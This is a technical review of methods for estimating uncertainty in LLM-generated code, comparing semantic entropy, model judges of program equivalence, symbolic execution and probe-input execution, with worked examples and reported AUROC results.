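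Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. On TriviaQA, the ten answers formed 3.9 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The gain from grouping was small, since entropy corrected for length but computed without grouping reached 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on CoQA.

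Farquhar and colleagues found a wider gap. Across 30 combinations of question set and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for P(True). The gap is probably wider partly because they asked the models for whole sentences, which can be reworded in more ways than the short phrases typical of TriviaQA.

Semantic entropy is suited to detecting only wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. If a model has learned a misconception and repeats it in every sample, the entropy is zero.

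*Semantic Uncertainty* introduced semantic entropy without proper theoretical grounding, according to *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), which derives the measure from the theory of uncertainty in classification. In that derivation, semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the answers themselves, rather than epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. A question with several good answers can therefore have high semantic entropy even if the model knows all of them.

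McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the discrete version comes out too low on average with ten samples, because ten answers often miss some of the meanings that the model could produce. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. If $n$ answers form $k$ groups, and $f_1$ of the groups have only one member, one of the ecologists' formulas puts the total number of meanings at

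$$\frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

In the ages example, ten programs form three groups and one group has a single member, so the estimate is 30/9, or 3.3. McCabe and colleagues combined this formula with another based on entailment probabilities. On factual questions, the resulting count flagged wrong answers as well as or better than many of the best alternatives, some of which are much more complicated. Much of the useful signal may therefore be simply the number of different answers the model might give.

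### Why entailment fails on programs

Entailment is a relation between statements that can be true or false, and a program is neither, so it is unclear what it would mean for `return sum(1 for age in ages if age > 60)` to follow from another line of code. DeBERTa still returns a label for a pair of programs, and when both were written for the same request, that label is nearly always entailment.

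Bouchard and colleagues ran the original procedure on the samples from their 1,711 problems. On more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, all eleven programs (the served answer and ten further samples) fell into a single group. Java problems occasionally produced two or three groups. A single group has an entropy of zero whether its programs are right or wrong, so most problems get the same score, and AUROC gives only half credit for a tie between a correct and a wrong answer. Suppose 90% of the wrong answers and all the correct ones score zero. AUROC is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, even though every answer that scores above zero is wrong.

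The measured values were about that low. AUROC was 0.48 to 0.56 on Java, 0.47 to 0.58 on SQL and 0.50 to 0.53 on Python, apart from one value of 0.74 for Gemini Pro on Python. Gemini Pro failed only about 95 of the 1,055 Python problems, so splits on a few dozen of those would be enough to raise the AUROC that far. It is unclear why the classifier would have separated this model's failures in particular.

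A score that skips the grouping step did better. It averages the classifier's probability that two programs do not contradict each other. With $y$ the served answer, $\tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_m$ the other samples and $P_c$ the probability of contradiction, it is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(1 - \frac{P_c(y, \tilde y_j) + P_c(\tilde y_j, y)}{2}\right)$$

This non-contradiction score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python. Grouping keeps only the classifier's most probable label, so a pair with a 5% chance of contradiction and a pair with a 30% chance can both count as equivalent. Averaging the probabilities preserves that difference. The result suggests that DeBERTa captures some information about programs, but CodeBLEU had a mean AUROC of 0.78 on the same Python problems, so comparing the wording directly works better there.

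The collapse also casts doubt on other work that applies entailment models to code. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) used a larger DeBERTa classifier to measure the diversity of meaning in samples for HumanEval, as it did for news summaries and reading questions. If that classifier also merges nearly all programs, the diversity figures for code are uninformative.

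### Asking a model whether two programs agree

Sharma and David had already argued that code needs its own test of equivalence, and they used formal program analysis. Bouchard and colleagues chose a method that needs no analysis tools. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two programs at a time and asked whether both would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. The model answered only "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent". They did not give it the task, so it could not mark a program down for misreading the request.

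The definition in the prompt also counts programs with "minor variations in edge case handling" as equivalent. In the ages example, groups A and B differ only for people aged exactly 60, which a judge could reasonably treat as an edge case. The judge would then put nine of the ten programs in one group, although three of the nine are wrong.

The grouping is greedy, meaning that it places each program once and never moves it. The served answer starts the first group and represents it. The judge compares each later program with the representatives of the existing groups in turn, and the program joins the first group whose representative matches. If none matches, the program starts a new group and represents it. In the ages example, the served answer could be a program from group A, followed by the other five from A, the three from B and the one from C. If the judge makes no mistakes, the procedure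 then needs 12 comparisons, whereas comparing all pairs would take 45.

Bouchard and colleagues compute three confidence scores from these judgements:

- **Functional equivalence rate** is the share of the other samples that the judge considers equivalent to the served answer.
- **Functional entropy** is the entropy over the groups, with each group's probability taken as its share of all $m+1$ programs. To turn it into a confidence between 0 and 1, one divides it by $\log(m+1)$ and subtracts the result from 1.
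- **Functional sets confidence** uses only the number of groups $|C|$ and equals $(m+1-|C|)/m$.

For the ages example with correct grouping, the functional entropy is 0.90, which gives a confidence of 0.61, and the sets confidence is 0.78. Both confidences are the same whichever program the user sees, but the equivalence rate is 5/9 (0.56) if that program comes from group A and 2/9 (0.22) if it comes from group B.

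The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models, with the mean in parentheses where it can be computed from the published results.

| Score | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence rate | 0.83–0.87 (0.85) | 0.62–0.69 (0.67) |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 (0.85) | 0.63–0.70 (0.67) |
| Functional sets confidence | 0.83–0.86 (0.85) | 0.62–0.70 (0.67) |
| Entropy or number of groups, with DeBERTa | 0.50–0.53, and one value of 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 |

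On Python, the judge-based scores beat every other signal in the study for all five models. P(True), the best of the signals that need little compute, averaged 0.80. Functional entropy also worked nearly as well for Gemini Pro, which solved 91% of the problems, as for GPT-4o-mini, which solved 51%.

On Java, however, the mean of 0.67 only equals that of CodeBLEU, which needs no judge. One of the three judge-based scores ranked first for three of the five models, but for two of those the lead was less than 0.005, far too small to be meaningful with 386 problems. Across all three languages, a judge-based score ranked first in 11 of 15 combinations of model and language. That count overstates how consistent the advantage is, since the clear and consistent gains are on Python.

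Bouchard and colleagues also tried weighting each program by its length-normalised probability, which brings functional entropy closer to the original semantic entropy. This lowered the AUROC for every model on Python, by up to 0.07, and barely changed it on Java. Counting programs without weighting them is therefore enough, at least for these models.

The scores are fairly well calibrated on Python without rescaling. The expected calibration error of the entropy-based confidence was between 0.04 and 0.15, depending on the model. On Java it was between 0.16 and 0.22.

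### Checking the judge

A judge can wrongly merge programs that behave differently or separate programs that behave alike. Bouchard and colleagues measured both errors by running the programs. They did this for the best and the worst of the five models on Python and SQL, but not for Java, where the scores were weakest.

They measured the first kind by purity, the share of groups with at least two members in which all members gave the same results. On 444 Python problems where they could compare outputs directly, purity was 96.1% for both Gemini Pro and GPT-4o-mini. Those figures leave out cases with runtime errors, and including them lowers purity to 94.7% for Gemini Pro and 93.5% for GPT-4o-mini. On SQL, where they could compare only whether queries passed or failed, purity was 93% to 97%.

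When all the programs behave alike, even a judge that merges everything produces a pure group. Many of Gemini Pro's groups are probably pure for this reason. The result for GPT-4o-mini, which failed about half of the Python problems, is better evidence that the judge can tell programs apart. For both models, purity reflects only the differences that the test inputs expose. If no input includes an age of exactly 60, a group that mixes `age > 60` and `age >= 60` looks pure.

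To measure how often the judge separated equivalent programs, the researchers took each set of programs with identical test outputs, found the largest group the judge had made from it, and counted the remaining programs as wrongly separated. On Python, these were 10.3% of the programs from Gemini Pro and 17.9% of those from GPT-4o-mini. Both figures are upper bounds, because some of these programs may behave differently on inputs that weren't tested.

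Wrongly separating equivalent programs raises the entropy. If the judge split one program off from group A in the ages example, the groups would have five, three, one and one members, and the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.17. Bouchard and colleagues call this error conservative because it exaggerates uncertainty. But someone who withholds answers with high uncertainty scores would lose some correct programs as a result.

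The choice of judge made little difference within one family of models. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, AUROC on Python stayed within 0.015 of the original. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the AUROC of functional entropy did not fall on Gemini Pro's programs and fell by 0.02 on GPT-4o-mini's own. The AUROC of the equivalence rate fell by 0.01 and 0.03, respectively. The equivalence rate depends on a few verdicts about the served answer, so a single wrong verdict usually affects it more than it affects the whole set of groups.

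To test whether order matters, the researchers shuffled the samples ten times on 100 problems. For GPT-4o-mini's Python programs, the AUROC of functional entropy varied only between 0.87 and 0.89. For Gemini Pro's, it varied between 0.89 and 0.94, and the AUROC of the sets confidence varied between 0.87 and 0.94. A model that fails about 9% of problems has only around nine failures among 100, so a changed score on one of them can shift the AUROC noticeably. The judge also adds variation because it sometimes gives a different verdict on the same pair. This made the equivalence rate, which cannot depend on order, vary by about 0.02.

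### What other tests of model judges have found

Studies that test models directly on program equivalence are less encouraging. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models. On independently written Python solutions to the same problem, OpenAI's o3-mini judged 84% of pairs correctly and GPT-4o-mini 65%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o-mini reached 91% when the correct solutions differed only in their variable names. On heavily restructured programs for graphics processors, o3-mini recognised only 28% of the equivalent pairs, so large differences in form can mislead a model judge as well as a text-based measure. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) reports that even simple edits to a program can change a model's verdict.

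*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) used contest solutions by human programmers and reported the two kinds of mistake separately. On Python, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 80% of equivalent pairs and 93% of non-equivalent ones. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 98% of equivalent pairs but only 7% of non-equivalent ones, because it called nearly everything equivalent. A weak judge can therefore fail in the same way as DeBERTa, and anyone who switches to a cheaper judge should check how many groups it produces. o4-mini's verdicts also changed from run to run, and it wrongly called programs equivalent more often on harder problems. The second finding is more worrying for uncertainty scores, since a warning is most useful on hard problems.

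In practice, a judge compares samples from one model, which tend to resemble each other more than these pairs of solutions by different people do. That similarity should make equivalent programs easier to recognise but may make small differences easier to miss. The purity figures are more direct evidence because they come from actual samples, but they cover only two models' programs and one judge.

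Current models are stronger, but a correct verdict still doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with unfamiliar syntax. Every model gave the correct verdict on at least 66% of the tasks. When the models had to write proofs that software could check, the share accepted on the first attempt ranged from 36% to 94%.

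In one example, both Opus 5.5 and Sol correctly judged an optimised graphics loop equivalent to the original. But Opus wrongly argued that two variables had the same values in both programs at the start of each pass of the outer loop. One program reset them at the end of a pass, and the other at the start of the next. When the models could revise their proofs after failed checks, the two strongest had more than 97% of their proofs accepted. All 200 pairs were equivalent, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models would wrongly group programs that behave differently. It does suggest a stricter judge, whose verdict of "equivalent" counts only if it comes with a proof that passes the check.

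### When a judge is preferable to running the code

Bouchard and colleagues prefer execution where good tests and a reliable environment exist, and argue for using a judge where these are missing. A judge also works the same way for every programming language, whereas running code requires a separate set-up for each.

A judge can also help when the code can run, because execution compares programs only on the chosen inputs. In the ages example, a judge that reads the code could notice that one program uses `>` and the other `>=`, even if 60 is not among the probe inputs. The prompt would have to treat such a difference as important, and it is not clear that the one used by Bouchard and colleagues does.

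Whether sampling or judging costs more depends on which model writes the programs. For GPT-4o on Python, ten extra samples cost 3.6 cents per problem and the judge cost between 0.2 and 1 cent. For the much cheaper Gemini Flash-Lite, the samples cost 0.5 cents and the judge between 0.9 and 5 cents.

Bouchard and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using a judge to propose the groups and then running a few generated tests on the pairs where its judgment is uncertain. For a pair like A and B, a single input containing a 60 would show whether they belong in the same group.

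## Grouping programs by what they do when run

A model judge gives an opinion about whether two programs agree. Running both programs on the same inputs gives direct evidence, though only about those inputs. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they return the same output on every possible input. With $f_1$ and $f_2$ the functions they compute and $X$ the set of inputs, that is

$$f_1 \equiv f_2 \iff f_1(x) = f_2(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in X$$

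Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether two programs are equivalent. To see why, take any program P and write two more: one that returns 0, and one that runs P and then returns 0. These two are equivalent exactly if P finishes. A procedure that decided equivalence would therefore decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) point out in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* that the problem is coNP-hard even for programs that always finish, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

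Disproving equivalence is often much easier than proving it, because a single input on which two programs produce different outputs is enough. Practical methods search for such an input and treat the programs as equivalent if they don't find one. The reliability of the resulting groups therefore depends on how good the search was.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program on variables that stand for unknown inputs. At each branch, it follows both sides and records the condition for each. The conditions along one path through the program make up its path constraint.

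For a list with a single age $a$, a program from group A in the ages example has two paths. It returns 1 if $a > 60$ and 0 if $a \le 60$. A program from group B returns 1 if $a \ge 60$ and 0 if $a < 60$. A constraint solver, a tool that looks for values that meet a set of conditions, can search for an age where the results differ. A returns 0 while B returns 1 only if $a \le 60$ and $a \ge 60$, so the solver finds 60 directly, whereas random ages would seldom include it. The number of paths grows quickly, however. A list of $n$ ages has $2^n$ paths, so any real tool has to limit how many it explores.

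Sharma and David used this technique to adapt semantic entropy to code. For each path, they recorded a trace, which consists of the path constraint and an expression for every variable in terms of the inputs. They counted two programs as equivalent if their traces matched wherever the path constraints were the same, up to a fixed depth. They used CrossHair, a Python tool, to search for counterexamples for up to ten seconds per pair, and put the two programs in the same group if it found none.

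This rule counts two programs as agreeing when the pair is too complicated to analyse, so it can miss real differences. Because the grouping enforces transitivity, one missed difference is enough to merge two otherwise unrelated groups. Each invalid program gets its own group.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe object to traces for the opposite reason. A loop and a recursive call can produce different traces even if they always return the same result, so comparing traces would split programs that belong together. This objection applies more to the algorithm as written than to the experiment, where two programs were separated only if a counterexample was found. Because of the time limit, the experiment was more likely to group programs that behave differently than to separate programs that behave the same.

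Time is the other constraint. Five samples make ten pairs, which take at most 100 seconds per task. A hundred samples make 4,950 pairs and could take almost 14 hours.

The experiment used 831 LiveCodeBench problems and two models that were already old, GPT-3.5 and CodeGen. Each model wrote five programs per problem, but CodeGen attempted only the 239 easy ones. Sharma and David computed the Pearson correlation between the uncertainty score and the share of tests that the model's top-ranked program passed. For a useful score, this correlation should be clearly negative.

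| Method | GPT-3.5, easy problems | CodeGen, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over symbolic groups, with length-normalised probabilities | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Entropy over symbolic groups, with all samples weighted equally | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| Mutual information over symbolic groups | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Original semantic entropy, with an entailment model | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The mutual information method puts an earlier answer into the prompt and measures how much the next answer depends on it. It needs extra requests and still did worse than entropy for both models.

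Entropy over symbolic groups still correlated with correctness on harder problems, at around −0.5 for GPT-3.5 on the medium and hard sets. The correlation is described as strong in the paper's abstract but weak in its list of contributions. Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variance that a straight-line fit accounts for, which is 31% for −0.56 and less than 10% for −0.31. Such a fit therefore leaves most of the variation in correctness unexplained. This may be partly because the score is coarse. Five equally weighted samples can form groups in only seven combinations of sizes, from one group of five to five groups of one, so the score has at most seven values.

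The contrast with the last row of the table is more convincing than the correlations themselves. In that row, the original method's score has almost no relation to correctness for either model, which fits the finding by Bouchard and colleagues that an entailment model puts nearly all programs into one group. Changing the test of equivalence made the score moderately useful.

### Where probe inputs come from

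Researchers can instead run every program on a fixed set of probe inputs and group the programs by their execution signatures. This needs no solver and works for any language they can run. It also takes far fewer steps than comparing pairs, since 100 programs and 20 inputs require only 2,000 short runs.

Probe inputs miss some differences. Suppose two programs disagree on a share $\delta$ of the inputs a fuzzer or a user might produce. As Ravuri and Amarasinghe set out, the chance that $m$ independent random inputs all miss the difference is

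$$(1-\delta)^m$$

They argue that most real bugs, including off-by-one errors, affect a sizeable share of inputs, so a few hundred random tests are very likely to expose them. The ages example supports this only if that many tests are run. If each input is a list of five ages drawn evenly from 0 to 99, about 4.9% of lists contain a 60. Ten such lists have a 61% chance of failing to separate groups A and B, and a hundred have a 0.7% chance. The formula also assumes independent draws, but real probe sets are often variations on a few originals.

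Fuzzing is the usual way to produce such variations. It starts from a few valid inputs, called seeds, and changes them at random. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on incoherence, uses a fuzzer whose changes depend on the type of the value. It raises or lowers a number by 1, 10 or a random amount, inserts, deletes or replaces characters in a string, and swaps, duplicates or removes elements of a list. Small changes are useful because bugs tend to occur near a limit. For example, subtracting 1 from the first age in [61, 30] gives [60, 30], for which A and B return different outputs.

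Valentin and colleagues took their seeds from the benchmark's test inputs, which an ordinary user doesn't have. They avoided seeds written by a model because a model's programs might do better on inputs from the same model. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) tested inputs generated from the parameter types alone, and the AUROC of its scores fell by 0.01 to 0.09.

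Ren and colleagues choose half of their 20 probe inputs more deliberately. They read the types in the function's signature and look up boundary values that often cause trouble: zero, −1, the largest integer and a tiny fraction for numbers, and an empty or one-element sequence for strings and lists. These inputs expose programs that crash on an empty list, but they wouldn't separate A from B, because the boundary there is 60, which comes from the task, not the type.

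A language model given the task could well suggest an age of 60. Ren and colleagues therefore use a model to generate the other half of the inputs, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe use one to generate all of theirs. The model supplies only inputs, so the comparison does not depend on it predicting the correct outputs. But a model that misinterprets the task may also leave out the inputs for which that misinterpretation changes the output.

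A model can also write inputs after reading the programs. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, describe ProbeGen, which shows a model two programs and asks for inputs on which they would behave differently. It runs both programs on those inputs and reports the outputs to the model. If the outputs all match, it asks again. In their main experiment this took up to 21 requests per pair, so it uses much more compute than fuzzing.

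ProbeGen compared about 10,000 generated programs with reference solutions for LBPP, a set of Python tasks. An estimated 18.7% of the programs that passed the unit tests still differed from the reference in a way that mattered. The rate for ordinary output is probably different, because the prompts asked for a variety of mistakes by telling the model to write as, for example, a "careless" or "tired" programmer. ProbeGen also missed some errors, since 5.9% of all the programs failed the unit tests although it had found no difference from the reference.

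### Crashes, timeouts and single differences

Grouping programs after they run requires rules for which outcomes count as the same. The choice of rules can turn complete agreement among the programs into complete disagreement.

If all ten samples have syntax errors and the rule puts them in one group, the entropy is zero and the model appears certain. Ren and colleagues instead treat each such program as agreeing with no other, so the ten samples get the highest possible uncertainty. This is better because none of the ten can be correct.

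Exceptions, the errors a program raises while running, are harder to classify. Given an empty list, one function that computes an average may divide by zero, while another calls a library that raises a statistics error. Ren and colleagues count two exceptions as agreement only if they have the same type, so these programs disagree on that input. Allamanis and Yin treat all exceptions as equal, so the programs agree. Neither rule is right for every task, because a difference in exception type can come from a different bug or from a harmless choice of library.

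He and colleagues compromise. Programs with identical signatures, including the same errors, go into one group. Between groups, they measure distance as the average disagreement over the inputs, and the disagreement on one input depends on how the programs ended:

| Outcomes of the two programs on one input | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Same output | 0 |
| Different outputs | 1 |
| One output, one error | 1 |
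| Two errors of different types | 0.8 |
| Two errors of the same type | 0.6 |

The last value reflects the possibility that two programs crash in the same way for different reasons. It also creates a sudden jump in distance. Two programs that crash identically on nine of ten inputs and return the same value on the tenth are in the same group, at distance 0. If they return different values on the tenth, their distance is 0.64 rather than 0.1, because the nine shared crashes now count as well. In these experiments, fitting the three values for errors to each model, instead of fixing them in advance, changed AUROC by no more than about 0.01.

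A timeout reveals even less than a crash, because the program might have returned anything if it had run longer. Ren and colleagues therefore do not count two programs as agreeing on an input when both exceed five seconds. In one HumanEval task, which is to count the $n$-digit numbers that start or end with 1, a model kept writing programs that check every $n$-digit number. That method is correct, but for $n = 10$ it must check nine billion numbers. All these programs timed out on large inputs, so the uncertainty score was high even though the programs were nearly the same. Ren and colleagues defend this as a safe failure, since a program that doesn't finish is of little use, but it is a false alarm for a user who needs only small values of $n$.

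The time limit varies between studies, from 0.2 seconds per input in He and colleagues' study to 60 seconds in Valentin and colleagues' study. A short limit mattered little on LiveCodeBench, where fewer than 2% of problems caused any timeout at limits of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. It could matter far more for programs that train a model or read large files.

Methods also differ in whether a single mismatch separates two programs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe require identical signatures, so one mismatch in a hundred inputs separates them. Ren and colleagues record the share of inputs on which two programs agree. In the ages example, A and B agree on four of the five inputs (0.8), while C agrees with each of them on only one (0.2). Exact matching treats all three pairs as equally different, so the result doesn't show that A and B are close, but a bug that affects few inputs is still enough to separate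 two programs.

Finally, exact matching requires deciding when two outputs are equal. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 on a computer gives 0.30000000000000004, so two correct programs can differ in the last digit. Allamanis and Yin accept decimal numbers that are nearly equal, and they compare only the first thousand elements of very long outputs. On BigCodeBench, where programs may use random numbers or write files, He and colleagues found exact matching too brittle, so they grouped programs by which conditions of the specification they met.

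### Invalid and weak inputs

Probe inputs can separate two acceptable programs. One of ProbeGen's searches compared two functions that count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. It found a difference only for text with Greek capitals. One function converted the whole text to lower case at once and the other converted each letter separately, which gives different results for sigma because it has a special lower-case form at the end of a word. Whether that is a bug depends on who will use the function. In other cases the input made no sense, such as a negative number of students, or the outputs were the same list in a different order when the task specified no order.

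Such false differences are common. Allamanis and Yin generated random inputs from the type annotations alone, and these exposed a difference from the reference in 72% of the programs that had passed the unit tests. ProbeGen's inputs did so in 43%. They then had a model use the task, the input and the two outputs to discard differences that didn't matter, which lowered ProbeGen's figure to 24%. About 77% of the remaining differences proved genuine when checked by hand, which gives the estimate of 18.7%.

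Allamanis and Yin used the probes to sort samples into groups and picked a program from the largest one. With the filter, that program passed the unit tests 44.6% of the time, compared with 40.6% for a random sample. Without the filter, it did no better than a random sample.

He and colleagues give an example from LiveCodeBench. The task is to replace every digit of a number with its largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555, and to add up the results for a list. Eight of ten samples take the largest character of the number, and the other two convert each character to a digit first. Those two crash on negative numbers because the minus sign can't be converted to a digit. The other eight return a meaningless value, such as 555 for −52. One negative probe input therefore split the samples into groups of eight and two, although the tests judged the served answer correct. Using a filter or stating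 the valid range of inputs would have avoided the split.

Weak inputs cause the opposite problem, because they fail to separate programs that behave differently. He and colleagues measured the quality of their inputs on LiveCodeBench, using ten inputs per task and programs from four models.

| Diagnostic | Range over the four models |
|---|---|
| Inputs on which at least one program runs without crashing | 85–90% |
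| Inputs that are not duplicates | about 95% |
| Runs that crash | 20–27% |
| Lines of code that the inputs reach | 92–94% |
| Branches that the inputs reach | 87–89% |

At least 10% of inputs crashed every program, and more than 20% of all runs ended in a crash. He and colleagues regard these runs as wasted and suggest generating inputs that respect the task's limits. Calling them all wasted is a little too strict, because a crash in only some of the programs helps tell them apart. The table omits tasks for which the fuzzer had no inputs, so the overall results are probably somewhat worse.

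High coverage also doesn't guarantee that the inputs will expose a fault. The input [61, 30] makes the faulty comparison in the ages function both true and false, so it reaches every line and branch, yet A and B both return 1. Stable results don't guarantee it either. Rerunning the fuzzer with different random numbers changed AUROC by only about 0.001, but a fuzzer that never produces a 60 would be just as stable. A more direct check is to plant small changes in a program, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and count how many of them change its output on the fuzzer's inputs.

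### Execution compared with wording and embeddings

Ren and colleagues computed their wording scores in a larger experiment, where they also ran the same programs and compared their embeddings. Eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote 100 programs per task at temperature 1. The four datasets covered writing functions (HumanEval and 200 tasks from MBPP), translating programs between languages (200 tasks from CodeNet) and repairing bugs (the 40 tasks of QuixBugs). They ran each program on up to 20 probe inputs and scored the pairwise agreement between programs with von Neumann entropy, the matrix counterpart of Shannon entropy. The embedding score, like the wording score, is an entropy over groups of similar programs.

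The table shows the range of AUROC over the eight models, with the mean in parentheses.

| Dataset | Execution | Wording | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.79–0.90 (0.85) | 0.57–0.63 (0.60) | 0.53–0.59 (0.55) |
| CodeNet | 0.66–0.91 (0.84) | 0.28–0.49 (0.39) | 0.31–0.48 (0.40) |
| HumanEval | 0.64–0.92 (0.76) | 0.41–0.85 (0.63) | 0.45–0.81 (0.58) |
| QuixBugs | 0.54–0.82 (0.68) | 0.41–0.90 (0.66) | 0.38–0.68 (0.58) |

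Grouping by execution had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, including all 16 on MBPP and CodeNet. For GPT-4.1-mini on MBPP, for example, it reached 0.90, against 0.63 for wording and 0.58 for embeddings. According to the paper's text, execution scored above 0.85 in every case on these two datasets, but six of the 16 values in the paper's table are lower, though execution still has a large lead over text.

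Five of the six exceptions are on QuixBugs, where execution tied with wording once and did worse four times, most clearly for Qwen2.5 7B (0.80 against 0.90). The sixth is DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval (0.71 against 0.74). Ren and colleagues attribute the QuixBugs results to the benchmark's small size, and their figures support this. GPT-4.1-mini had a 96.7% chance of solving a QuixBugs task within five attempts, averaged over the 40 tasks. If two tasks had gone unsolved in all 100 samples, the average could not have exceeded 95%. At most one task was therefore unsolved, and AUROC depends on where that task ranks, so the difference of 0.002 between wording and execution for this model is meaningless. By the same reasoning, the model had at most three unsolved tasks on HumanEval, which makes MBPP and CodeNet better evidence.

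AUROC here measures how well a score identifies tasks where all 100 samples fail, not how likely a single sample is to be wrong, as it did in the earlier results on wording. Ren and colleagues also report correlations with correctness as strong as −0.98, which need a separate check.

In this comparison, execution differs from the text-based methods in both how it compares programs and the formula it uses for the score. An experiment by He and colleagues suggests the formula is not essential. On LiveCodeBench with GPT-4o-mini, a score that appears to be plain entropy over the execution groups had an AUROC of 0.82, close to the 0.83 and 0.84 of their two distance-based scores.

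It is less clear that execution beats a good model judge. The distance-based scores had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on LiveCodeBench across four models, while Bouchard and colleagues reached 0.83 to 0.87 on the same benchmark by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash whether programs were equivalent. The two studies share only two models and used different temperatures, so the small gap is weak evidence that the judge is better. The judge that He and colleagues tested in their version of semantic entropy reached only 0.61 to 0.69. How well a judge works evidently depends on the model and its instructions, just as how well execution works depends on the inputs the programs are run on.

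## Turning agreement into one number

Once the sampled programs are in groups, a formula turns the pattern of agreement into a single score. In the ages example, groups A, B and C have six, three and one members. The distance between two programs is the share of probe inputs on which they differ. It is 0.2 between A and B, and 0.8 between C and either A or B. Some formulas use only the group sizes, and others also use the distances. Only a few depend on which program the user sees.

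### Scores from group sizes

With $p_i$ the share of the programs in group $i$, the entropy over the groups is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.898$$

The maximum for ten programs is ln 10, or 2.30, so the example reaches 0.39 of the maximum. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of groups instead would give 0.82. That version is less useful because an even split between two groups and ten programs that all behave differently would both score 1.

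The number of groups, here 3, is a cruder score because a nine-to-one split and an even split both count as 2. Sharma and David left open whether the count alone tracks correctness, but later results from Bouchard and colleagues suggest it does.

Neither score would change if A and B disagreed on all five inputs instead of one. The simplest score that depends on the served answer is the share of the other samples that disagree with it, which is 1 minus the functional equivalence rate. This score is 0.44 for a program from A, 0.78 for one from B and 1 for C.

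All these scores need several samples. Semantic entropy probes are meant to avoid this by predicting the entropy from a model's internal activations while it writes a single answer. Rakasi and colleagues found that, for code, the probes' predictions correlate only weakly with correctness.

### Scores that include distance

He and colleagues argue that two programs that differ on one input out of ten should not count the same as two that differ on all ten. Their semantic distance entropy, or SDE, multiplies the shares of each pair of groups by the distance $d_{ij}$ between them:

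$$\mathrm{SDE} = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

For the ages example, SDE is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.108. If all three groups disagreed on every input, SDE would rise to 0.27, while the ordinary entropy would stay at 0.898.

SDE is closely related to incoherence, the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. To estimate incoherence, Valentin and colleagues pick two sampled programs at random for each input, possibly the same one twice, and check whether their outputs differ. In the ages example, the chance of a difference is 0.54 on the input that contains a 60, 0.18 on three others and 0 on [20]. The average is 0.216, exactly twice the SDE, because a random draw can pick each pair of groups in either order. The factor of two holds whenever every difference in outcome counts as 1, as it does here because no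 program crashes. Leaving out the draws that compare a program with itself would raise the estimate to 0.24.

SDE is therefore half the expected incoherence, and incoherence, unlike entropy, has a proven link to the error rate. But in experiments by He and colleagues, SDE predicted failures far better than incoherence did, which is hard to reconcile with one being half the expected value of the other.

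They also define a version for the served answer, called dominant semantic distance entropy, or DSDE. With $c^*$ the group that contains the served answer, it is

$$\mathrm{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq c^*} p_i\,d_{c^*,i}$$

If the user sees a program from A, DSDE is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.14. It is 0.20 for a program from B and 0.72 for one from C. The average over the ten programs the user might have seen is 0.216, the same as the expected incoherence.

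DSDE separates C clearly from the rest, but A and B are only 0.06 apart even though one is correct and the other is wrong. By the share of samples that disagree, they are 0.33 apart. Grading by distance makes a nearly correct program look almost as safe as a correct one. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict how many tests a program passes, but less reasonable if a single failed test makes the program wrong.

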